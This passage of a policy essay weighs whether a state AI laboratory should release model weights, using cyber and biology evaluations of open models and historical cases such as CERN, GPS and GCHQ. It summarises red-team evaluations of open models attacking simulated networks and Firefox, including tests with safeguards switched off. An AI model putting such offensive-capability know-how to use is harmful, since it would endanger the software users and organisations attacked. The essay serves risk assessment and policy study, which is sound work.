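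This design is strong for an open-weight release because few attackers could train a model as well as its developer. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result holds only for the methods of 2025. Someone with better methods might get more out of the same weights, which OpenAI cannot take back. The finding of low marginal risk in biology also depended partly on what others had already published. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, so its low marginal risk did not mean that it was bad at biology.

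Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. A private owner can therefore do this kind of testing without state involvement, at least for a model weaker than the ones it sells.

### Filtered training data and trials with novices

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on the rest. The filtered models did poorly on tests of the subject and about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

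Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information given to them, as a search tool might do. The models were also small. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what its developer left out. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to write software as to find flaws in it. A state owner could compromise by publishing a filtered model and keeping a complete one for approved laboratories, but it would have to decide this before training, when the filtering happens.

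None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure that with uplift trials, which randomly assign some people to use AI and compare them with a group that has only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related tasks in a real laboratory. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success by a factor of about 1.4, but the data were consistent with anything from a small reduction to more than a doubling.

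Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with AI were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet. Manual skill may explain part of the difference, since laboratory tasks such as keeping a cell culture alive take more than correct answers. Both trials used models that are now well behind the frontier, so the laboratory result is weak reassurance about current ones. A state deciding whether to publish a model's weights also needs to know what open weights add to hosted access, but the trials measured what AI adds to the internet.

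### How far behind open models are

The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates this delay at four to seven months for hacking.

In the first of its two kinds of test, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the eight hardest usually require an expert with at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched a closed model released five months before it.

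The second kind of test was a longer one, on a simulated corporate network called 'The Last Ones', where a model has to complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines. UK AISI thinks this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline range. UK AISI gives the network results less weight, partly because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't plan over a long period, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

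Several other groups have made similar estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, examined the later GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also tracks general capability, as does the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identified the first public closed model with the same score and counted the days since the closed model's release.

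| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
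| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months |

The lag is shorter than it was in 2024, when, as Özcan and colleagues note, Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than most estimates for GLM-5.2, and an earlier Epoch AI average for general capability was three months, compared with four now. The choice of tests also affects the answer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cautions against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the concerns of its time.

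UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Open models seem to have since repeated at least part of that jump. In late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without human help.

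### The assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how much a single figure for the lag can leave out. Moonshot offered hosted access to the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
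|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-building score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The exploit-building test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 made more progress on them than GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best closed models reached it for about half of the flaws. A model can therefore be a few months behind on average and still be unable to do what defenders worry about most.

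On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models did so in six or seven. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the equivalent safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so those models' results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence.

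### From tests to real harm

The Last Ones has no human defenders and no security software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure there was a route through the network. A real company may have none of these weaknesses, or it may have worse ones, so the number of steps a model completes does not show how many crimes would succeed.

Ament and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 under more realistic conditions, against current versions of web browsers in an offline environment. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users, which gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Using only what was public at the time, GLM-5.3 found a way to read files from a visitor's computer in all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers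 spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. They also reported one unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

The experiment shows that an open model can break into widely used software at a price many criminals could afford. It does not show that criminals have done so, and Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. Defenders can use the same models to secure their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang thinks attackers may still have the advantage, at least for a while, because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all.

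Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this was not evidence of safety. Models have improved a great deal since, so the earlier record is little evidence about current ones. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot prove it safe. A state that required proof of safety would therefore never publish a frontier model. It could instead publish models until there was proof of harm, but it might then be unable to recall a harmful one.

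### What users gain

Lower cost is the easiest benefit to measure. UK AISI compared open models with older closed models of similar ability, using the developers' advertised prices. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Open weights may not explain all of these large savings, because the open models were several months newer and AI of a given quality tends to get cheaper over time whether or not developers release the weights. A fairer test would compare open and closed models of the same age and ability, but such pairs are rare at the frontier.

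Published weights let other companies host a model and compete on price. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of these companies, Fireworks, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice as many as OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March 2026. The two figures come from different months, but they show that businesses use open models on a large scale.

Economists have no good estimate of what open-weight models are worth to a whole economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of them, so they cite estimates from related fields. A 2021 European Commission study valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and a 2024 econometric study credited open-source software with about 2.2% of national output in the long run. Both are loose comparisons, because anyone can read a paper or run most open-source software on an ordinary computer, but an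 ordinary computer can't run the largest AI models.

The evidence on how open weights benefit research mostly measures activity. In July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models, held more than 200,000 text-generating models. Toh and Jain note that many public models are modified versions of a fairly small number of originals. People do alter open models, then, but these counts don't measure how many of the results are valuable. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of UK AISI's work on how models function internally.

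The British tests give some direct evidence about independent auditing. UK AISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on computers that did not belong to their developers, so neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek could have changed the model during the test or cut the testers off. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the two institutes assessed it. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. A state laboratory could give auditors private access without publishing anything, but the auditors would then need the government's permission to examine its own model.

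Downloading a model also protects users against losing access to it. UK AISI points out that no provider can alter or retire a downloaded model, which matters to a hospital or a foreign ministry that has built its systems around one. Hedlin (2026) adds in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that companies like to keep confidential data on computers they control. The export controls that Washington briefly placed on Anthropic's newest models in 2026 show that foreign customers of American firms can lose access. Nobody seems to have measured how much this protection is worth. It is also incomplete, since a supplier can still refuse to share its next model, and a government can restrict the chips that run the current one.

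### The hardware that large models need

Few people could run the largest open models at home. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 35 H100s. Compressing each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, would reduce this to 18. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

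A university, a large company or a government can afford such a system, and smaller users can rent one or pay a hosting company. For most people, the open release of a very large model would therefore mean cheaper and more varied hosted access. The need for hardware does not stop criminals with some money, as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox show, but it makes them easier to notice if hosting companies choose to look.

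A state that wanted citizens to run AI on their own laptops or phones would help them more by publishing a good small model than by publishing its largest one.

### What four to seven months would buy a state

Suppose a state laboratory finishes a model as strong as the best closed models and keeps the weights. If open developers continue to trail by four to seven months, withholding the weights delays the spread of the capability by about that long and achieves little afterward, because an equally strong open model will have appeared.

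The delay from withholding a model also depends on the laboratory's lead over its best closed rivals. It is roughly that lead plus four to seven months, so a three-month lead gives seven to ten months. A laboratory five months behind gains two months at most, and an equivalent open model may already exist. By this measure, a slow state laboratory has little security reason to withhold anything. These figures are only averages, and Kimi K3's failure on the hardest part of the exploit test shows that a particular ability can take longer to spread.

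The sum assumes that open developers would progress at the same speed without the state's model. That may be wrong, because developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of building GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The suspicion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If it is correct, a state that sold hosted access to the world's best model would help others copy it, even if it kept the weights secret. Refusing hosted access as well could then delay others by more than seven months, but only if no private company offered a similar model to copy from. Publishing the weights would help imitators most, because they could start their next model from the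 state's.

A state could also take over the leading open developer and stop its releases. In Raschka's comparison, the best open model in early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept its weights private and Ergo had been the next best open model, the open frontier would have fallen back by 84 days. The loss would be smaller if other Chinese models lie between the two, as they may. If one owner stopped releasing weights, open AI would slow by a few months at most, as long as other developers continued.

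Raschka dates each closed model from its public release and notes that laboratories may have had equally capable models in private before then. A state that never offered hosted access might therefore stay ahead for more than seven months after it finished training. For the same reason, outsiders would struggle to tell how far ahead it was.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders still have to repair those flaws and get the repairs to users, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a repair can help attackers. An owner that gave no one access to the model would gain the same months but leave the flaws in place. An owner that withheld every new model would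 also keep the public permanently several months behind the frontier.

### Tiered release

Because a model becomes less dangerous as others catch up, several writers want developers to have more options than publishing or withholding it. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would get stronger ones, with stricter identity checks for more capable models. Only approved organisations could use frontier models, through hosted access and without downloading them.

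Toh and Jain want regulators or an independent body, rather than developers, to assign the tiers. Such regulation would bind public and private laboratories alike. A state that owned a laboratory could apply the same scheme without passing a law, but it would then be assigning tiers to its own models, as private developers do now.

Some companies already release models in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot planned a delay of up to 11 days for Kimi K3. Delays this short give testers a chance to find problems, but defenders would have much longer, four to seven months, if the developer waited for an equivalent open model. A public owner with no competitors to beat could wait that long and publish each model once it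 added little risk. The model would also be less useful by then, since users could already download something similar.

Hedlin would rather governments pay for safer open models than restrict them. Under this proposal, the US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies, so the public would get the weights without owning a lab.

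## What public research organisations released, kept secret or sold

States have owned valuable and dangerous technologies for much longer than they have owned AI developers. Public research organisations, which are laboratories and institutes funded mainly by the state, have given some inventions away, kept some secret and sold licences for others. They often did so for reasons that would also come up in decisions about model weights, although few of these inventions were as expensive, as easy to copy and as open to misuse as a frontier model.

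### The Web

Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. On 30 April 1993 two CERN directors signed a declaration that put the basic Web software in the public domain. The declaration, quoted in CERN's *Licensing the Web*, gave up all the laboratory's intellectual property rights to the code and let anyone use, copy, change and distribute it.

According to Berners-Lee (1993), in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*, CERN's directors said they released the software to promote compatibility and common standards in networking, and that the release set no precedent for other CERN software. CERN Courier's *CERN’s ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to CERN's founding Convention of 1953, which rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results 'published or otherwise made generally available'. The remark about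 precedent suggests that the directors did not think this rule obliged them to give software away. Still, CERN had no military reason to withhold the software and no Web business that the release could harm.

The Web grew quickly after the release. Berners-Lee counted more than 70 servers in May 1993, and CERN counts over 500 by late that year, when the Web carried 1% of internet traffic. The release probably explains only part of this growth, because traffic on CERN's own server had already been more than doubling every four months for two years, and an American centre had just produced Mosaic, a popular browser.

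By 1994 CERN's staff worried that a company might take the code and claim rights over it, so CERN released the next version of the server under an open-source licence. The laboratory kept the copyright but gave everyone a permanent right to use and change the program. It later preferred 'copyleft' licences, which require anyone who distributes an altered version to share its source code. A state laboratory could attach similar terms to model weights, which might stop a company from closing off an improved version but would not deter a criminal from misusing the model.

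### The human genome

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read human DNA, funded mostly by governments, with a large contribution from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, its leading scientists and funders agreed to post new DNA sequences in public databases, within 24 hours if possible. Rivals could then use the data before the scientists who produced it had published a paper, so the rule came more from an agreement with the funders than from scientists' usual competition to publish first.

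Public funders had not always wanted this. In the early 1990s the US National Institutes of Health, which later paid for much of the project, applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments. It dropped the applications in 1994 after many scientists objected.

From 1998 a private company, Celera, read the same genome as the public project and sold access to its data. If Celera read a gene first, it could restrict the gene's use for up to two years, until the public project read the gene again and put it in the public domain. To measure the effect of these restrictions, Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later research and product development on these genes with that on genes the public project read first. The published version, Williams (2013), estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced both by about 20–30%, and that the loss persisted after the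 genes entered the public domain.

Williams ran the comparison in several different ways and found a reduction each time. This was to address the possibility that the public project had read the most promising genes first, which would make Celera's look neglected for other reasons. The result concerns the effect of restriction, so a public laboratory that sold its data on Celera's terms would presumably have done the same damage. It also suggests that waiting a year or two before releasing a model could do lasting harm, though researchers who cannot get one model's weights can often use another's, and the human genome has no such substitute.

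### Landsat images

The US government's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. From 1985 to 2001 a commercial operator, EOSAT, ran the programme and charged up to $4,400 an image, according to the US Geological Survey, which keeps the archive. The government then took the programme back and charged much less, but did not make the images free until 2008.

The change began in January 2008, when two officials, Barb Ryan of USGS and Mike Freilich of NASA, signed a policy paper proposing free access. USGS lists the Interior Department, the White House budget office and Congress among those who then had to agree. The government gave up little revenue, since sales of the images brought in only $4.5–5 million at their peak in 2001, according to Geospatial World. Most buyers were federal agencies, their contractors, and universities that depended on federal grants,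 so the government was largely paying itself and bearing the cost of the paperwork. The theoretical argument that domestic sales are only a transfer was almost literally true here.

| Landsat images supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Per day | 53 | 5,775 |
| Per year | 25,000 (fiscal 2001, the best year) | More than 1 million (fiscal 2009) |

The daily and yearly figures both come from USGS. They overstate the gain, because people download free images that they would never have paid for and may never use. USGS also estimates that the images are worth $3.45 billion a year to users at home and abroad, but some of that value would exist even if users had to pay. Even if free access accounted for only one-hundredth of the estimate, the gain would still be about $35 million a year, seven times the best year's revenue.

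A frontier laboratory's sales are far larger than Landsat's, and many of its customers are private companies or foreigners, so a finance ministry would be less willing to give up the revenue. Free access to Landsat images also did not become permanent in 2008, and ten years later the Interior Department considered charging again. It could not have taken back the images it had already released, but it could have charged for new ones. A state laboratory could likewise publish one model and sell access to the next.

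### GPS

In 1996 President Clinton promised that the government would remove the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal by 2006 and review it each year from 2000. He removed it at the first review, on 1 May 2000, which made civilian receivers up to ten times as accurate.

Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, says the defence secretary recommended the change after consulting other departments and the head of the CIA. Threat assessments had concluded that it would have 'minimal impact on national security', and the military had shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy in one region without affecting everyone else. The deliberate error had also become less useful, because the government's own Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that let ships near American shores remove most of it.

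Commercial interests favoured openness too. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a White House fact sheet, reported more than 4 million users and forecast that the market for GPS applications would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. The government charged nothing for the signal, and American companies made money from the devices that used it.

GPS resembles hosted access more than an open-weight release, because users receive a signal while the government keeps the satellites. The government could have restored the deliberate error in the civilian signal until it replaced the older satellites, although it decided in 2007 to buy new ones without that feature. The case is good evidence that a state, even a defence ministry, will open up a service with military uses once it has another way to protect itself, but weaker evidence that it would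 publish something it could never switch off.

### Nuclear weapons data

In August 1945, days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the US Army published a general account of how it had made the bomb, partly to settle what the scientists could discuss in public. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian commission to own the bomb factories and their products. The act also created a category called 'restricted data', which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. Such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

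The secrecy applied to allies as well. Britain had contributed scientists to the wartime project, but the act cut it off from most of the results, and it tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949. Spies inside the American project had passed it many of the designs the US government was withholding, which is commonly thought to have saved it a year or two. A state that withholds model weights faces the same risk, because anyone who copies the files has the complete model.

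Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, and the following year American scientists presented a good deal of reactor research at a conference in Geneva. The government was able to publish much of what was useful for generating electricity while keeping weapon designs secret. AI developers can attempt a similar separation by filtering dangerous subjects out of a model's training data, but a single set of weights is harder to divide into public and secret parts than a collection of reports.

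This secrecy is little evidence about ownership, because the act would have bound a private inventor of the bomb just as tightly.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. James Ellis, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought of a way round this in 1969. Singh explains it with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. The receiver hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key, so anyone can lock a message in a box but only the receiver can open it. Two younger colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, found the mathematics to make this work in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ classified the work top secret. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found the same methods independently and began publishing in 1976, and their work now protects banking and shopping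 on the internet.

Ellis defended the secrecy in an internal note in 1987. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible, so an agency should reveal a secret only when it can gain nothing more from keeping it. By that test, GCHQ should have disclosed its discovery years earlier, since the method was widely known by the mid-1980s. Singh, who interviewed two of the agency's cryptographers, writes that GCHQ was about to disclose it in 1987. Then *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright, embarrassed the government, and GCHQ kept the discovery secret for another ten years.

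GCHQ disclosed its encryption discovery in December 1997. A spokesman told the New York Times that the disclosure was part of the new Labour government's drive for openness (Wayner, 1997, *British Document Outlines Early Encryption Discovery*). GCHQ was alone in having a working method for about three years, but kept it secret for 24. Military secrecy can explain the first few years. The last ten fit the theory that officials avoid disclosures that might bring them trouble, even when the secret no longer protects anything.

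Secrecy also limited what people did with the idea. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ did not think of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, because a military organisation did not face ordinary business problems. Whitfield Diffie, one of the Stanford inventors, told Wayner that Ellis had admitted to him that the outsiders did much more with the idea. Diffie is hardly a neutral source, but his account agrees with Schneier's.

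GCHQ has since become more willing to share its research. In a speech, *Front doors and strong locks*, its then director Hannigan (2016) concedes that the agency was 'not instinctively keen to share with academia'. He attributes the change to the end of the Cold War, the growth of academic research and the importance of encryption to ordinary people. By then GCHQ had published several of Cocks's later advances. It had also published a failed design for encryption that would resist quantum computers, so that other researchers could learn from it.

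### MP3 and Wi-Fi patents

Two public research organisations became well known for selling licences to their inventions. The Fraunhofer Society, which runs dozens of applied research institutes in Germany, helped invent the MP3 format for compressing music. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, patented a way to send data quickly by radio inside buildings, where signals bounce off the walls. Both methods became part of international standards, so manufacturers worldwide needed licences to use them.

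According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, no more than a third of its budget may come from the basic grant that the German federal and state governments provide. It has to win the rest in contracts, and it calls this pressure a source of 'entrepreneurial thinking'. The split was much the same when MP3 income was at its height. Fraunhofer's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2007*, records €94 million of licence income that year, more than a fifth of what it earned from industry, and calls the income from audio coding unusually high. Between 2005 and 2007 Fraunhofer put €236 million of licence income into a reserve for its own research.

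Some of the MP3 money paid for a new audio research centre in Erlangen, to which Fraunhofer committed €60 million, Radio World reported. Karlheinz Brandenburg, one of the format's inventors, told IPOI, the Irish patent office, that the royalties had paid for a huge amount of research and created hundreds of jobs at Fraunhofer. The best argument for letting a public laboratory sell its work is that the income from one successful invention can fund several more without taxpayers' money.

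CSIRO had a similar incentive, because from the late 1980s the Australian government expected it to earn around 30% of its income from outside sources. It received its US patent on wireless LAN technology in 1996, invited manufacturers to take licences, and went to court when they did not. Australian Geographic's *Wi-fi creator CSIRO wins $220m law suit* reports that 14 companies settled for A$205 million in 2009 and that a second round brought in over A$220 million in 2012. CSIRO's *Wireless LANs* (2014) adds that by 2012, 23 companies covering about 90% of the industry had signed licences, and total revenue had passed A$430 million.

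Most of that money came from American and Asian manufacturers, so selling appealed to Australia in a way that selling Landsat data never had to the United States. The cost to users was small, because manufacturers were expected to have sold more than five billion devices containing the invention by the end of 2013, and CSIRO earned about nine Australian cents on each.

Selling patent licences restricts people less than selling hosted access to a model. An inventor has to publish the method to get a patent, so researchers could read how MP3 and Wi-Fi worked from the start. Patents also expire. Fraunhofer's licensing programme for MP3 ended in April 2017, when, as Fraunhofer IIS's *Alive and Kicking* (2017) explains, the last patent in it ran out. Weights that a laboratory keeps private have no such expiry date. (State telephone operators hold many patents too.)

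### Two simulation codes from one department

The US national laboratories make a better comparison than CERN and GCHQ, because the Department of Energy owns them all but they treat their software differently from one another. CERN and GCHQ differ in almost every respect, so it is hard to learn much about ownership from comparing them.

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, publishes LAMMPS, a program that simulates how atoms and molecules move. Anyone can download and change the source code, and researchers in many countries have added to it. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, develops MCNP, which simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use MCNP to design reactors and radiation shields, but the US government controls its export because the same calculations can help someone design a bomb. People who want a copy apply to a centre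 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which checks who they are before supplying one. Toh and Jain propose that AI developers make similar checks for their stronger models.

Both cases have the same owner but differ in perceived danger, which suggests that perceived danger affects release more than public ownership does. A state AI laboratory might likewise publish its small models and make people apply for the large ones.

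However, danger may not explain the whole difference. Argonne, another of the department's laboratories, helps develop OpenMC, an open-source program that does many of the same calculations as MCNP. CERN and its partners publish Geant4, which also simulates particles passing through matter. Since anyone can download these programs, publishing MCNP might add little risk. MCNP may still be controlled because it grew out of weapons work and always has been, while OpenMC began at a university. If so, an AI model that starts in a defence project could stay restricted long after open models have matched it.

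### How closely the cases resemble model weights

Few of the historical cases combine high cost, irreversibility and danger as frontier weights do.

| Case | Cost to produce | Could the owner take it back? | Danger officials saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web software | Low | No | Little | Released |
| Human genome data | High | No | Little | Released |
| Landsat images | High | No, but it could charge for new ones | Little | Sold, then released |
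| Accurate GPS signal | High | Yes | Serious at first, small by 2000 | Degraded, then released |
| Nuclear weapons data | High | No | Extreme | Kept secret |
| Public-key cryptography | Low | No | Serious | Kept secret until 1997 |
| MP3 and Wi-Fi methods | Moderate | No, but it could charge for use | Little | Sold |
| MCNP | Moderate | No | Serious | Supplied to approved users |

The genome data look most like the weights of a model that officials consider harmless, because they took years of expensive work to produce, cost almost nothing to copy and became more useful as more people worked on them. The nuclear data are the only case in the table in which officials saw a grave danger in releasing something that was expensive to produce and could not be recalled once published, and the government kept them secret.

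The nuclear comparison is still a poor guide to most models. In 1946 only the United States had a bomb, whereas open-weight models now trail the best closed models by a few months, so withholding a model protects much less. But stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because the thief can rent the necessary computers, while building a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely.

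GPS and public-key cryptography may be better guides for a model that is dangerous when new and ordinary soon afterwards. Openness became less dangerous in both cases because of outside developments. The US military found a new technique that reduced the risk of open GPS, and outsiders discovered public-key cryptography for themselves. The US government had scheduled a review of its GPS restriction and lifted it at the first opportunity, in 2000. GCHQ had no such schedule and took more than twenty years to disclose its cryptography work. A state laboratory that had to reconsider each withheld model on a fixed date would be more likely to release it promptly once the danger had fallen.

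### Public and private owners of the same invention

In some of these cases, a public and a private body held much the same thing, so they can be compared more directly. The Human Genome Project gave away human genome data, while Celera sold it. Landsat images became cheaper when the US government took Landsat back from EOSAT, a commercial operator, and later became free. Both comparisons support the view that public ownership leads to openness, although in each case the technology seemed safe and the public owner had little revenue to lose. The US government had also handed Landsat to EOSAT in the first place.

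In cryptography, by contrast, academics at two private American universities published what GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, had kept secret. The MIT inventors' method was patented in the United States, so companies there had to pay to use it, but anyone could study it. GCHQ's purpose probably explains the difference, since an intelligence agency benefits from knowing things its adversaries do not. The public owners of the MP3 and Wi-Fi patents did about what a company would have done with them, including going to court.

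The pattern fits the theory that release depends on the kind of public body in charge. OpenAI would keep selling access under Fraunhofer's budget rule, but an intelligence agency that owned it might stop selling OpenAI's best models to the public.

### Which cases become famous

People remember these cases because their results were remarkable, so they are a biased sample of what public laboratories do. CERN has released a lot of other software that few people outside physics have heard of. In 1993 the University of Minnesota, also a public body, announced that it would charge some users of Gopher, a rival to the Web. Gopher soon fell out of use, and advocates of public technology rarely mention it.

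Laboratories can usually expect to earn less than the best-known sales suggest. Fraunhofer's *Technology Transfer* lists about 7,000 active patent families, each covering one invention. Fraunhofer's licence income from industry was €198 million in 2025, an average of about €28,000 per family. Most inventions probably earn much less, because Fraunhofer's most successful patent pools are still those for audio and video. A finance ministry that expected every laboratory to match the success of the MP3 would usually be disappointed, though a frontier model that already has paying customers is more likely to earn money than a new patent.

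Secrets are the hardest to count, because historians know only about those that somebody has disclosed. A list of inventions by public organisations drawn up in 1996 would have left out GCHQ's then-secret work on public-key cryptography and given American academics all the credit. Any list made today probably has similar gaps, so public laboratories may have kept more secrets than the known cases suggest.

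## How state telecom firms have treated their technology and their AI models

State telecom firms resemble a nationalised AI company more closely than research institutes do, because telecom firms have paying customers and usually have to cover their costs. For most of the twentieth century, these firms tightly controlled their technology. Some now publish model weights for anyone to download.

### What customers could attach to the network

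Until the 1980s, a single state body ran the telephone network in most European countries, and often the post as well. It decided which telephones and modems customers could connect, and in many cases it was the only supplier. In West Germany, connecting an unapproved modem was a criminal offence.

The operators argued that faulty equipment could damage the network or injure their engineers. A badly built device can indeed put a dangerously high voltage on the line, but the rules also protected the operators' income from renting out equipment.

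AT&T, the private company that ran most of the American network, had similar rules. It tried to ban the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. A court overturned that ban in 1956, and in 1968 the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, struck down AT&T's general ban on other companies' devices. The commission later let customers attach any equipment that met a published technical standard, and the network kept working. Monopoly therefore seems to explain these restrictions better than state ownership does. The case also shows that an owner can defend a commercial restriction on safety grounds even when a much narrower rule would prevent the harm.

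European operators could write the rules for their own competitors, a power AT&T lacked. A 1988 European Commission directive ended their exclusive rights over equipment and required governments to transfer device approval to an independent body. A government that both owned and regulated AI developers would have the same conflict of interest.

### Cyclades and Transpac

In the 1970s the French state funded two designs for a national computer network. Louis Pouzin led Cyclades at IRIA, a public research institute for computing, and the telephone administration developed Transpac.

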